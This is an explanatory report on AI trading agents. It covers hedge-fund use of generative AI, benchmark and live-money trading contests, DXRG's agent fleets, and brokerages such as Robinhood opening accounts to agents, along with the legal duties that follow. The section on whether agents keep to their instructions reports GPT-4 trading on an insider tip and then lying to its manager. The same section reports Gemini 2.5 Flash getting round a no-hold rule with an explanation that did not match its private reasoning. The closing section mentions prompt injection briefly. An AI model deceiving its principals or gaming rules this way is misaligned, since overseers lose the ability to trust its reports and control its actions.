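The last column contains little useful information. Mehta's claim to have beaten several benchmarks can't be assessed without knowing which ones, because almost any fund has beaten some benchmark. Poesis has a specific monthly figure, a loss of 0.3% in October 2026, when the S&P 500 fell by almost 1%. But a person with 30% of her money in an index fund and the rest in cash would have lost about the same.

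People still write the mandate in every case, and even the most autonomous of these funds is well short of full delegation. A client who dislikes the results can usually withdraw her money on the dates the fund allows.

### Whether generative AI can find alpha

Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund firm Citadel, said in 2025 that generative AI made staff more productive but fell short at finding alpha. Many of the firms above are betting that he is wrong, although their founders disagree on why. Mehta argues that AI can take in far more information and consider more opportunities than people, whose cognitive limits hurt their decisions. John Bailey of Lumenai thinks the advantage from information has already collapsed and the remaining advantage is the ability to adapt.

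A story from Man Group fits Griffin's distinction rather well. One of its portfolio managers had an agent transcribe a podcast in which an engineer at a large cloud company said that big data centres were becoming hard to find. The manager could infer that the industry would probably need better networking between them. The agent supplied a source the manager would probably have missed, but the podcast did not show which shares would benefit or whether their prices already reflected this.

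Access to the same models also weakens Mehta's argument. If every fund can have an agent listen to the podcast, the price will soon reflect the insight. Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, expects some datasets to stop being sources of alpha. They may even become a source of risk, since everyone will trade on them. For quantitative research, Fernando says, "Simply trying to use a frontier model will get you nowhere" without good underlying data. This view favors Man Group, which has collected data for decades, but it is consistent with the study by Cao and colleagues, in which analysts gained from having both new data and AI.

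Backtests by newer firms deserve particular suspicion because a backtest of a language model partly measures what the model remembers from its training data. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites research in which the performance of language-model strategies fell by half or more on data from outside the test period.

Bridgewater's fund is probably the best evidence against Griffin's claim, because it has traded billions of dollars for more than two years and made money. But its returns don't show how much generative AI contributed, since the fund grew out of Bridgewater's own machine-learning technology and added models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others later. Griffin also spoke before the models of 2026 existed. His doubt was reasonable given the evidence he had, and most of the funds that could refute it haven't traded for long enough.

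### Planned and actual headcounts

If AI is displacing investment professionals, firms should need fewer of them, and new firms hope they will. Poesis has 10 employees and thinks it could manage billions of dollars with fewer than 100. Epicenter Capital has three people and an agent called Eve, which follows earnings calls, reads company filings and suggests stocks, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Meet Eve, AI Brain Behind Ex-Coatue Trader's Fund* (2026). Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* recounts a 2025 argument that agents could in theory replace nearly every function of a fund company, including the chief executive.

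These numbers are less dramatic than they seem, because small funds have always had small staffs. Bridgewater's Artificial Investor team has 80 members for a fund of about $4.5 billion, or some $56 million per person. If Poesis grew to $5 billion and 100 employees, it would manage $50 million per person. Man Group has around 1,750 staff and, by AI Street's figure, $214 billion, or about $120 million per person. The comparison is rough, because Bridgewater's team also builds tools for the main fund and Man Group runs many large, simple portfolios. But it shows that a small staff doesn't prove that a fund is automated.

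More work per person need not mean fewer people, either. In Bloomberg's *Fleet of AI Bots Will Supercharge Hedge Fund Power, Nettimi Says* (2026), Divya Nettimi, the founder of the hedge fund Avala Global, imagines an analyst using a fleet of agents to cover 200 stocks instead of 20. A firm could then employ a tenth as many analysts, or it could keep them all and cover companies it previously had no time for. Man Group seems so far to be doing more of the second. Its use of AI, measured in the units of text its models process, rose 86-fold in the first half of 2026, yet Collier said the firm had not begun to discuss how spending on AI should compare with salaries.

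The figures for Poesis are a forecast by founders who are raising money, whereas the drop from 600 jobs to two on Goldman Sachs's trading desk had already happened.

Firms are changing the kind of person they want sooner than the number. Fernando looks for recruits who are happy to automate a whole process without being "in the weeds", and admits that this is hard for engineers who enjoy finding faults. Man Group's safeguards depend on people who can read an agent's code line by line and spot mistakes. They learned this by writing such code themselves, the part of the job new recruits will do least.

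## Tests of AI agents that trade on their own, 2023 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers and start-ups have given language models real or simulated trading accounts and published many of the trades and results. No person approves the orders. Each agent works under a mandate, often one as short as "make as much money as possible". These public tests are more open than funds such as Bridgewater's, which publish a few returns and hardly any trades.

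### One turn of a trading agent

A language model runs only when it receives a request. A program called a harness calls it at set times, gives it information and turns its answer into orders. Each of these rounds is called a turn.

*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published by the start-up Nof1, includes a complete example from Alpha Arena, its October 2025 contest in which six models each started with $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on 19 October, the contest software sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long block of text. The text gave the state of the account, which was worth $10,259 and had one open position, along with recent prices for six coins and several indicators calculated from those prices, but it included no news.

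The model wrote out its reasoning and then returned a short structured answer with instructions to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, take the profit at $111,000 and cut the loss at $106,361. The answer also included a condition that would cancel the plan, a brief justification and a confidence score of 0.72.

The harness sent the order to the exchange, and the agent bought at $108,026. The position was worth about $67,000, or 6.5 times the whole account, and was backed by roughly $3,350 in collateral from the account. A fall of less than 4% would have led to liquidation, in which the exchange closes a position because losses have used up most of the collateral. The order to sell at $106,361 was meant to prevent that. Over almost 16 hours, the model processed new data 443 times and held the position each time. Bitcoin then reached $111,000, the exit price the model had chosen, and a standing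 rule closed the position for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

Other harnesses ask for a different kind of answer. In *LiveTradeBench*, by Yu, Li and You (2025), the model sees its holdings, current prices and recent news, and returns a percentage for every investment. The percentages must add up to 100%. If the portfolio is worth v, the model assigns a share a to a stock, and the stock's price is p, the software adjusts the holding to

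q = va/p

shares. An agent with $1,500 of Nvidia in a $10,000 portfolio that answers "20%" therefore buys another $500.

Some agents can also call tools before they decide. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with ten tools. These agents can set triggers that start an extra turn when something happens in the market, and they must end every turn with a particular tool call.

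A trading test measures the model and its harness together, because small details of the harness can change the trades. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them as oldest to newest, despite a note explaining the order, so they mistook rising prices for falling ones. Models also behaved inconsistently when the text used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing.

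### Why past data misleads

Backtests are cheap and fast, but their results can mislead when the language model's training data covers the test period. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. If it buys shares near the bottom of that month's crash, it may have reasoned well or it may be drawing on data about the recovery.

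Models can memorize specific price movements from their training data. In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5, without searching the web, correctly described how Apple's share price had moved in 2021. They therefore tested models on data from March to June 2025, after the training data of the main models ended. Later models' training data will cover spring 2025 too, so Chen and colleagues plan to keep replacing the test data.

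In *PORTBENCH*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) had ten Chinese models from 2026 manage portfolios through four past periods, and compared each with a portfolio that divided its money equally among the same assets. The models achieved a higher Sharpe ratio in 90% of comparisons for 2015–16, 77% for 2020, 50% for 2024 and none for the falling market of 2022. They were presumably trained on a great deal of text about 2022, so such training doesn't guarantee good trading in the period it covers. Overall, the models did better in 54.2% of 120 comparisons, a slim lead that memory of the periods may have inflated.

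### Simulated money at live prices

In a live test, the model has to decide before anyone knows what prices will do. *When Agents Trade*, by Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), introduced one, Agent Market Arena. The table compares its design with the three tests above that used simulated money.

| Test | Period | Models | What they traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | March to June 2025, replayed | 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 large US stocks |
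| Agent Market Arena | August and September 2025, live | 5, up to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Two US stocks, bitcoin and ether |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days to 24 October 2025, live | 21, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 15 US stocks; ten prediction markets |
| PortBench | Four periods between 2015 and 2024, replayed | 10, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Six asset classes |

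All 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on stocks, with GPT-4.1 earning the most at 6.3%. But the main results don't include the return from buying the same 15 stocks on the first day and holding them, so they can't show whether the trading helped. On prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, only four of the 21 models made money. GPT-4.1 lost 34%, and another model lost 58%.

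To check whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns using decisions that were several days old. If the agents were responding to fresh information, acting late should have cost them money. Delays cost them about 2% on prediction markets. On stocks, decisions that were two days late did very slightly better than prompt ones, so there was little evidence of good timing. A model's general ability didn't help much either. Scores on LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers, had almost no correlation with returns on stocks (0.05) and a negative correlation with returns on prediction markets (−0.38).

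StockBench compares the models with a simple baseline of buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them, which earned 0.4% in four months. Eight of the 13 models earned more, up to 2.5%, although Chen and colleagues write in their summary that most models struggle to beat this baseline. The differences are small, and three runs of Kimi-K2 returned an average of 1.9% with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. The researchers also left out trading costs. In a separate comparison, every agent did worse than the baseline when prices fell in early 2025 and better when prices rose from May to August.

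Agent Market Arena combined five models with four agent designs. The simplest design was a single model with a memory. In the more elaborate ones, several copies of a model played the staff of an investment firm, with analysts who reported to a portfolio manager. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design matters more than the model, but two of their results make this doubtful. One design lost the same 29.15% on Tesla with all five models, and its results on each of the other three assets were also the same across models, which suggests that changing the model never changed its orders. Another design lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 but gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a difference of about 60 percentage points when only the model changed.

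They also conclude that agents consistently beat buying and holding, but none of the agents did so with Tesla. Its share price rose 46.9% in the two months, and the best agent made 40.8%.

### The Alpha Arena contests

Nof1 used real money because simulations leave out some difficulties of trading, such as other traders who try to profit at the agent's expense. The first contest ran for about 17 days, until 3 November 2025. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no expiry date. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the results.

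| Model | Gain or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

Together, the six models lost 28% of their money. The two winners had both doubled theirs by 27 October and would have finished with far better results if the contest had ended a week earlier. Each of the six models made a profit on only 25% to 30% of its trades. Qwen3-Max still came out ahead, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

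In the trial runs, the models kept taking tiny profits that didn't cover their trading fees. Nof1 then changed the instructions to encourage fewer, larger positions, and introduced leverage. These changes reduced fees but let the models take much bigger risks, as in the bitcoin trade above. Some models still traded a lot. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, while Claude made 38.

A later round moved to US technology stocks. Eight models each entered four two-week contests, with $10,000 per contest. According to Business Standard in May 2026, they lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in six of 32 cases. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated harness and good data. This conclusion suits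 his company, which is building a system for people who want to create trading agents, but the contest results support his claim that the models can't make money by themselves.

The blog Flat Circle looked at 11 trading contests for AI models. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two, so reading only about the winners gives far too favourable an impression. Public results may also understate how well agents trade, because a firm whose agent works has good reason to keep quiet. Magis' *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* makes this point in its title and describes the public results so far as no better than random.

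### Two fleets of agents in 2026

Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group (DXRG) provide the largest record of how agents behave when thousands of ordinary users set them up. DXRG built and ran both systems it studied. Contests with a handful of accounts can't show much about agents' behavior at that scale.

The first, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users put real money, in the cryptocurrency ether, into 3,505 accounts called vaults. Each vault had its own agent, all running the same model, Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes, an agent could buy or sell any of 12 memecoins, or do nothing. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble.

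The median vault returned about 49% of the money its owner put in, and 16% of vaults made a profit. Fees were 2.3% per trade, so an agent that moved its whole balance into coins and out again 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices never changed. As a group, users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so a minority of vaults must have done much better than the median.

The second fleet, DXAP, traded about 100 perpetual futures. The record covers 8 June to 15 August 2026, when roughly 100 agents were active at a time. Most accounts started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices, while a few users traded with real money. Nearly all the active agents used Qwen3.7-Plus.

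In the four days to 15 August, the agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of individual traders on the same exchange. This gap could easily be luck, because the comparison includes only 353 trades by agents, and agents that trade on the same day are exposed to the same market movements. If the trades were independent, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points and a nine-point gap would be convincing. But Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring the shared exposure makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, and correcting for it raises the standard error to about 6.5 points. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the individuals did (78% of new positions against 60%), so a few days of falling prices would have hurt their results more.

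The fleet's losses over a longer period are better evidence. By 26 July it had lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 even without fees. On 12 July no user was in profit. The results would probably have been worse with real money, because the simulation left out some trading costs and liquidated positions later than the exchange would have.

### Sliders, screens and strategy text

Users of both fleets set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, to control settings such as how often to trade and how much risk to take. They could also describe a strategy in their own words. In DXAP, each step on the risk slider raised leverage by an average of 0.425, so leverage was about 1.7 higher at the top setting than at the bottom. Market conditions and recent profits had much less effect. Barton and colleagues conclude that the settings and software around the model determine its behaviour more than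 anything in the strategy text does.

Their own data suggest a narrower conclusion. When users named a particular leverage in the text, agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The two fleets handled conflicts between the text and the slider in opposite ways. In the first, insistent instructions to trade raised activity at the lowest slider setting only from 1.5% of turns to about 4%. In the second, such instructions led agents to trade far more often than the slider allowed. Users can't know which instruction an agent will follow unless the designer has decided this and explained it to them.

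Precise instructions seem to work better than vague ones. In the first fleet, owners who gave concrete numbers were more likely to make a profit. Among the 87 owners who used the controls but never the chat, 41% made a profit, compared with 16% of all vaults. These owners chose how to give instructions, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The list of contracts shown to the agents also influenced what they traded. At each turn, DXAP agents saw nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. They could trade any of about 100, but 46.5% of their new positions were in listed contracts, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice.

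To check whether the contracts on the list simply deserved the extra attention, the researchers compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which had just missed it. Contracts in these two places are very similar, yet agents opened 290 positions in the third and 160 in the fourth. The researchers estimate that listing a contract made agents 1.75 times as likely to choose it, with a margin of error from 1.49 to 2.06. This is the clearest causal result in the record. Users who thought their agent was choosing from the whole market had left part of the choice to whoever designed the list.

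### Leverage, exits and stated risks

With leverage of 5, a 20% price move against a position wipes out the money the agent put into it. A careful trader uses less leverage on contracts whose prices swing more. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the contract's volatility on the previous day. The table shows the least and most volatile groups.

| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
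|---|---|---|
| Hourly volatility | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

An agent that used leverage of 5 in the calmest group would have had to use about 0.9 in the most volatile group to take the same risk. The formula for dividing savings between stocks and cash would have cut leverage much further, because it divides by the square of volatility.

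Only 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidated positions, 128 belonged to agents with a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) and the trading-frequency slider at 5. These agents held about 11% of all positions, so around 18% of their positions ended in liquidation. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had 411 positions and no liquidations. Users choose both the strategy and the slider setting, so much of the danger came from their decisions before the first trade.

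DXRG tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents stated this distance for 45% of new positions but chose the same position sizes as before. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think that agents were more likely to state the distance when they were already trading aggressively, so the difference doesn't show that stating it caused the losses. But there is no sign that stating it restrained the agents, so a careful paragraph about risk above an order may have had no effect on the order.

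The agents were also poor at keeping gains. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours. About half of those positions still closed at a loss, and only 13% kept half of the possible gain. Some of this shortfall was unavoidable, because nobody can reliably sell at the best moment. A fairer comparison is with a simple rule that automatically closes every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The researchers calculated that this rule would have improved the result by 0.39% per position, or about $20 on a $5,000 position, mostly by avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable.

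A better model might not have helped. In June 2026 the researchers gave 416 recorded situations to Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models and compared each decision with the best one available in hindsight. The three models performed almost equally well. When a situation was repeated and the agent had to trade, Claude changed its choice 35% of the time and the Qwen models 90% to 95% of the time, but neither Claude's choices nor the Qwen models' were better than chance. Running the 416 situations cost $204 with Claude and $8 with Qwen3.7-Plus. The recordings covered only seven days, so they can't rule out a modest advantage for one model. Claude Fable 5 is the newest model in any of the tests described here, and the results may not hold for models released since.

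DXRG builds harnesses, so its conclusion that builders should improve the harness first favours its own line of work. But it had little to gain from publishing its fleets' losses, and it also discloses three earlier findings it had to retract.

### How long a record must be

Suppose an agent earns an average of μ a year above the risk-free rate, with volatility σ. After T years, luck will typically have moved its average yearly return by σ/√T. Dividing the average by this amount gives the t-statistic:

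t = μ / (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers often want a t-statistic of at least 2, which an agent with no real advantage would reach only about 2% of the time. The test must then last (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years.

| Sharpe ratio | Record needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4.5 | 50 trading days |
| 9.3 | 17 days in a market that never closes |

A Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is respectable for an ordinary portfolio, and few funds keep one above 2 for long. The best of the 21 agents trading stocks in LiveTradeBench had a ratio of 2.64 over 50 trading days. That gives a t-statistic of about 1.2, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. If 21 agents without skill traded independently, there would be a 38% chance that at least one of them reached a t-statistic of 2.

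A high t doesn't necessarily show skill, either. The best Tesla agent in Agent Market Arena had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 over two months, or a t of about 2.6, but holding Tesla shares over the same period gave a ratio of 6.00 and a t of 2.4. Both results were high mainly because the shares did well in those two months. To test for skill, researchers should apply the formula to the difference between the agent's return and that of a suitable benchmark, using the volatility of that difference.

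An agent's results can depend on chance even when it makes thousands of trades in the same few days. DXRG ran groups of agents with identical instructions and found differences of about $3,500 between them. In one case, it ran the same agent on two schedules 15 minutes apart, and one version lost $88 while the other made $21. Many contests rank models on differences that could come from timing alone.

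### The Claude Portfolio

The Claude Portfolio attracted far more attention than its record could justify. From March to early August 2026, an account on the social network X published investments based on ideas from Anthropic's Claude. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance researcher at the University of Florida and one of Qian's co-authors on Agent Market Arena, ran the account, which had no connection with Anthropic. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that the portfolio gained about 19%, compared with 12.2% for the S&P 500, and that its followers had invested $27 million.

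The portfolio was ahead by 6.8 percentage points after five months. It was more concentrated than the index and also held gold, so this calculation assumes that its lead had a volatility of 15% a year. Luck alone would then typically move the lead by almost 10 points in either direction over five months, which gives a t-statistic of only about 0.7. At the same pace, the portfolio would have needed more than three years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Hedva Ber, deputy chief executive of the investment platform eToro, told Globes that a fair test takes three to five years and must include falling markets.

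According to a fund manager interviewed by Globes, Lopez-Lira said that Claude suggested ideas, while he checked them and placed the trades himself. That is closer to trade-by-trade approval than to a mandate. Outsiders can't tell how many bad ideas he rejected, so even a longer record would not have shown that Claude could invest on its own.

The account went offline in August without explanation, and so did a similar one for Grok. Lopez-Lira continued to promote a portfolio based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The portfolio had gained 74% in 12 months, compared with about 20% for the S&P 500. That lead is more impressive, but when someone runs several portfolios, the one that gets the most publicity is likely to be one of the luckier ones.

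### Whether agents keep to their instructions

An owner who delegates trading to an agent needs it to respect limits as well as make money. In a 2023 simulation, Jérémy Scheurer and co-authors had GPT-4 act as a trader at an imaginary firm. They told the model that the firm's managers disapproved of insider trading, and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. Under pressure to improve its results, the model often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

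The live tests of 2025 and 2026 didn't give agents inside information, so they can't show whether newer models would do the same. But Nof1 saw a milder version of this behavior during its preparations, when it temporarily barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from answering "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning included the fact that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then submitted a new trading plan with a bland explanation and went back to holding. This followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, and the explanation, which is what people would normally read, didn't match the private reasoning.

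Other failures look more like confusion than evasion. A Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to sell after a 0.5% gain, at about 4,486, but wrote down a target of 4,477.47. It later identified the discrepancy but kept the position. In the DXAP fleet, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the old text three weeks later. Owners control delegated decisions partly by withdrawing instructions, which failed here because the agent's memory still contained the old strategy.

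Limits on losses are harder to keep, because a falling market can push a portfolio past them. Zhao and colleagues asked their ten models to manage money for cautious, balanced and aggressive investors, each with a limit on how far the portfolio could fall. In the rising market of 2024, every model stayed within every limit. In replays of the market falls of 2015, 2020 and 2022, all ten broke the cautious investor's limit at least once. Nine kept to the balanced limit throughout, and all ten kept to the aggressive one. A test on 2024 alone would have missed the failures for cautious investors, who care most about the limit.

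Agents do better when software holds them to their own plans. In the DXAP fleet, Barton and colleagues examined 131 exits from positions with automatic orders to sell at a chosen loss or gain, and the agent had not abandoned its plan in any of them. These orders protect a position only if they reach the exchange, and during one 48-hour period a technical error left 24 of 35 new positions without them.

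## Brokerages open customer accounts to AI agents, 2026

In spring 2026, US brokerages began letting ordinary customers give AI agents access to their accounts. The investing app Public started rolling out its version on 31 March, and the trading platform Moomoo followed in April. Robinhood opened its platform to agents on 27 May, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did so on 11 June, and the finance company SoFi launched Composer later that month, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood has roughly 29 million customers, so its choices affect the most people.

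### Outside agents and built-in agents

Robinhood's first version required customers to supply their own agent. They connected it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI system use another company's services. A customer pasted a link into Claude, ChatGPT or a similar program on a desktop computer, logged in, and opened a separate account for the agent. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, described the audience as "early adopters of agents", CNA reported.

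In the last week of September, Robinhood added agents that work inside its app and require no technical knowledge to use. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named an agent, picked one of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and could then type requests such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

By mid-November, customers could choose between the two versions. The table draws on Roberts, Robinhood's pages and a guide from the comparison site Finder.

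| | Outside agent | Built-in agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Almost any that supports the standard | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Set-up | On a desktop computer | A few taps in the app |
| Approval of each trade | Available to some customers | On by default, but removable |
| Scheduled or continuous trading | Depends on the outside program | Demonstrated in September, still "coming soon" afterwards |
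| Cost of the model | Whatever its provider charges | Luna free until the end of 2026; standard usage rates for the others |

Approval is therefore least certain for the agents Robinhood knows least about. At launch, Robinhood (2026) promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate".

### What the account settings limit

The separate account is the strongest protection because it limits losses however badly the agent behaves. If the saver with $100,000 moves $5,000 into it, the agent can lose no more than 5% of her savings, as long as it cannot borrow or sell short. At launch, agents could trade only shares and could not use margin (money borrowed from the broker). Robinhood has since added options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) and cryptocurrency. Finder notes that agents still can't place orders that combine several options or transfer cryptocurrency out of the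 account.

The separation applies to trading but not to information. According to Robinhood, an outside agent can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once that information reaches the company that runs the agent, that company's terms govern it.

Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. This guards against a single large mistake, such as an order for $5,000 instead of $500, but does little to prevent many small ones. An agent that trades its full $500 limit and loses 1% each time it buys and sells would lose $500 after 100 rounds, even though no single order would look unusual.

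Robinhood employees had to accept an *AI Agent Agreement* before they tested the company's built-in agent with their own money. The agreement lets an agent run scheduled tasks as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal day of US share trading. With approvals switched off, a task can keep trading until the user pauses or deletes it. The final customer contract may differ.

If the saver switches approvals back on at 11 a.m., the agent can send no further orders without her consent, but any order Robinhood has already received stands. She would have to cancel waiting orders herself, if there was still time, and sell any unwanted shares at the current price. The agreement also warns testers that they may miss quotes and disclosures they would have seen when placing a trade by hand, and makes them responsible for looking these up afterwards. It tells them not to complain to the agent,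 because the agent does not pass complaints on.

The testing agreement includes terms for margin accounts. If Robinhood extends margin to customers' agents, the separate account would no longer limit a customer's losses to what she deposited.

### Uptake

By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for outside agents, according to figures Robinhood gave to Roberts. Finder later put the number at about 200,000, with a total trading volume of more than $1.6 billion. At that count, the accounts equal 0.7% of Robinhood's customers and average about $8,000 of trades each. Since volume counts both purchases and sales, an agent that bought $4,000 of shares and then sold them would reach that average. Some of these accounts may never have traded.

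Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but does not define the word. It almost certainly does not mean trades. With 150,000 accounts, 30 million trades would be 200 per account per day, or about one every two minutes while the stock market is open. At that rate for just one month, the $1.6 billion of volume would work out to about $2.50 per trade. The figure makes more sense as a count of every request an agent sends, including requests for prices and balances. An agent that checks ten prices every five minutes sends 780 requests in a trading day, even if it makes no trades.

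Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported. This is an optimistic guess from a company that sells the service, but it isn't absurd. A small group of very active traders could produce that share. If 2% of customers used agents, and each traded 12 times as much as a customer without one, agents would execute about 20% of the volume. The figure would also include orders that customers decided on themselves and only asked the agent to place.

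### The line between carrying out orders and giving advice

A broker that only carries out orders has far lighter duties than a firm that chooses investments, which explains much of how these products are designed.

US law recognises three main arrangements. In a self-directed account, the customer chooses and the broker executes. The broker must seek the best price reasonably available, but it doesn't have to judge whether the purchase is wise. If the broker recommends an investment, a 2020 rule called Regulation Best Interest requires it to act in the customer's best interest when it makes the recommendation. A registered investment adviser has a fiduciary duty, meaning an obligation of care and loyalty to the client throughout the relationship. Robo-advisers in the US generally register as advisers.

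| Arrangement | Who chooses the investments | Duty over the quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed account | Customer | None for the broker |
| Broker's recommendation | Customer, after the broker's suggestion | Best interest, at the time of the recommendation |
| Account managed by an adviser | Adviser | Fiduciary duty, for as long as the relationship lasts |
| Robinhood's agent account | Often the agent | Robinhood treats it as self-directed |

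Customers of Robinhood's group of companies can use Robinhood Strategies, a managed portfolio service run by a registered adviser, or ask an AI agent to build a portfolio in a self-directed account. Software may choose most of the shares in both cases, but a company owes the customer a duty to choose well only in the managed service.

Roberts reports that Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions to advice a customer gets from the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable for an outside agent, because the customer picked the agent, another company runs it, and Robinhood receives its orders much as it would receive the customer's own.

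It is less convincing for the built-in agent, which the testing agreement describes as a "first-party experience" powered by another company's model. Robinhood supplies the agent's tools, interface and included skills, and their design can influence trades, as the list of contracts did in DXRG's second fleet. When US regulators decide whether a broker has made a recommendation, they consider whether its message was tailored to the customer and would reasonably influence her to trade. An agent that reads her holdings and tells her to sell one seems to fit that description quite well, even if another company trained the model.

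Robinhood's plan to charge by usage for the more capable models could also become an issue. Brokers can give advice without registering as advisers only if it is incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. Robinhood could argue that it is charging for computing, while a customer's lawyer might argue that the customer is paying for advice.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Under MiFID II, the EU's main investment law, a firm that picks investments at its own discretion under a client's mandate is managing a portfolio, so it must first find out about the client's finances, goals and experience, and check that its choices suit her. A firm that only carries out a client's order for ordinary shares does not need to do this.

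Scalable Capital, a German broker, and Bitpanda, an Austrian platform best known for cryptocurrency, require customers to approve an agent's orders or set rules for them in advance. Both methods make it easier to argue that the customer decided, because she either approves each order or sets rules that leave the agent little or no discretion. eToro's agent portfolios are closer to a mandate, since the agent runs a portfolio instead of submitting individual orders to the customer.

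Approval doesn't remove every legal duty, though, because a personal recommendation counts as advice even when the customer makes the final decision. If a broker's own agent suggested that the saver sell $4,800 of shares, her approval would show that the broker was not managing her portfolio, but the broker might still have advised her. Letting customers bring an outside agent avoids this problem because the suggestion doesn't come from the broker.

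### Who answers for a bad decision

Suppose the saver asks her agent to invest cautiously in established companies. The agent relies on an old article, puts $3,000 into a company that has since run into trouble, and loses half of it. Under Robinhood's terms, she bears the $1,500 loss because customers "assume all risk" for their agents' orders. Robinhood says it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents, but it offers to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and to help resolve disputes. This might help her show that the agent misunderstood her, but the terms do not promise a refund.

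The testing agreement goes further on illegal trading, making the user fully responsible if the agent's orders amount to market manipulation, "regardless of whether you intended it". Spoofing, for example, normally requires intent, but an agent could place and cancel orders in the same pattern without its owner knowing. Under the contract, the owner could have to pay for an investigation even if she lacked the intent needed to be guilty of the offence.

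US securities law also voids any contract term that waives a customer's protections under that law. If the SEC or a court decided that a built-in agent's suggestions were the broker's recommendations, Regulation Best Interest would apply regardless of what the customer had agreed to. Nobody has settled that question yet, so the contract terms are good evidence of who will pay at first but weaker evidence of who would win a dispute.

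The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, listed AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 oversight report. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarises the warnings. Agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, leak sensitive data or make decisions that are hard to follow. General-purpose agents often lack the knowledge for complex financial tasks, and an agent trained to pursue a badly chosen goal could harm investors. FINRA recommends that brokers track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them.

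This advice is hard to reconcile with a broker's statement that it does not monitor agents. However, FINRA was mainly addressing systems that firms use themselves, and it did not clearly say how much a broker must do about a customer's agent.

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions about AI agents in brokerage accounts, and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, including supervision and best execution. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers have. Other questions concerned false or manipulated information, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

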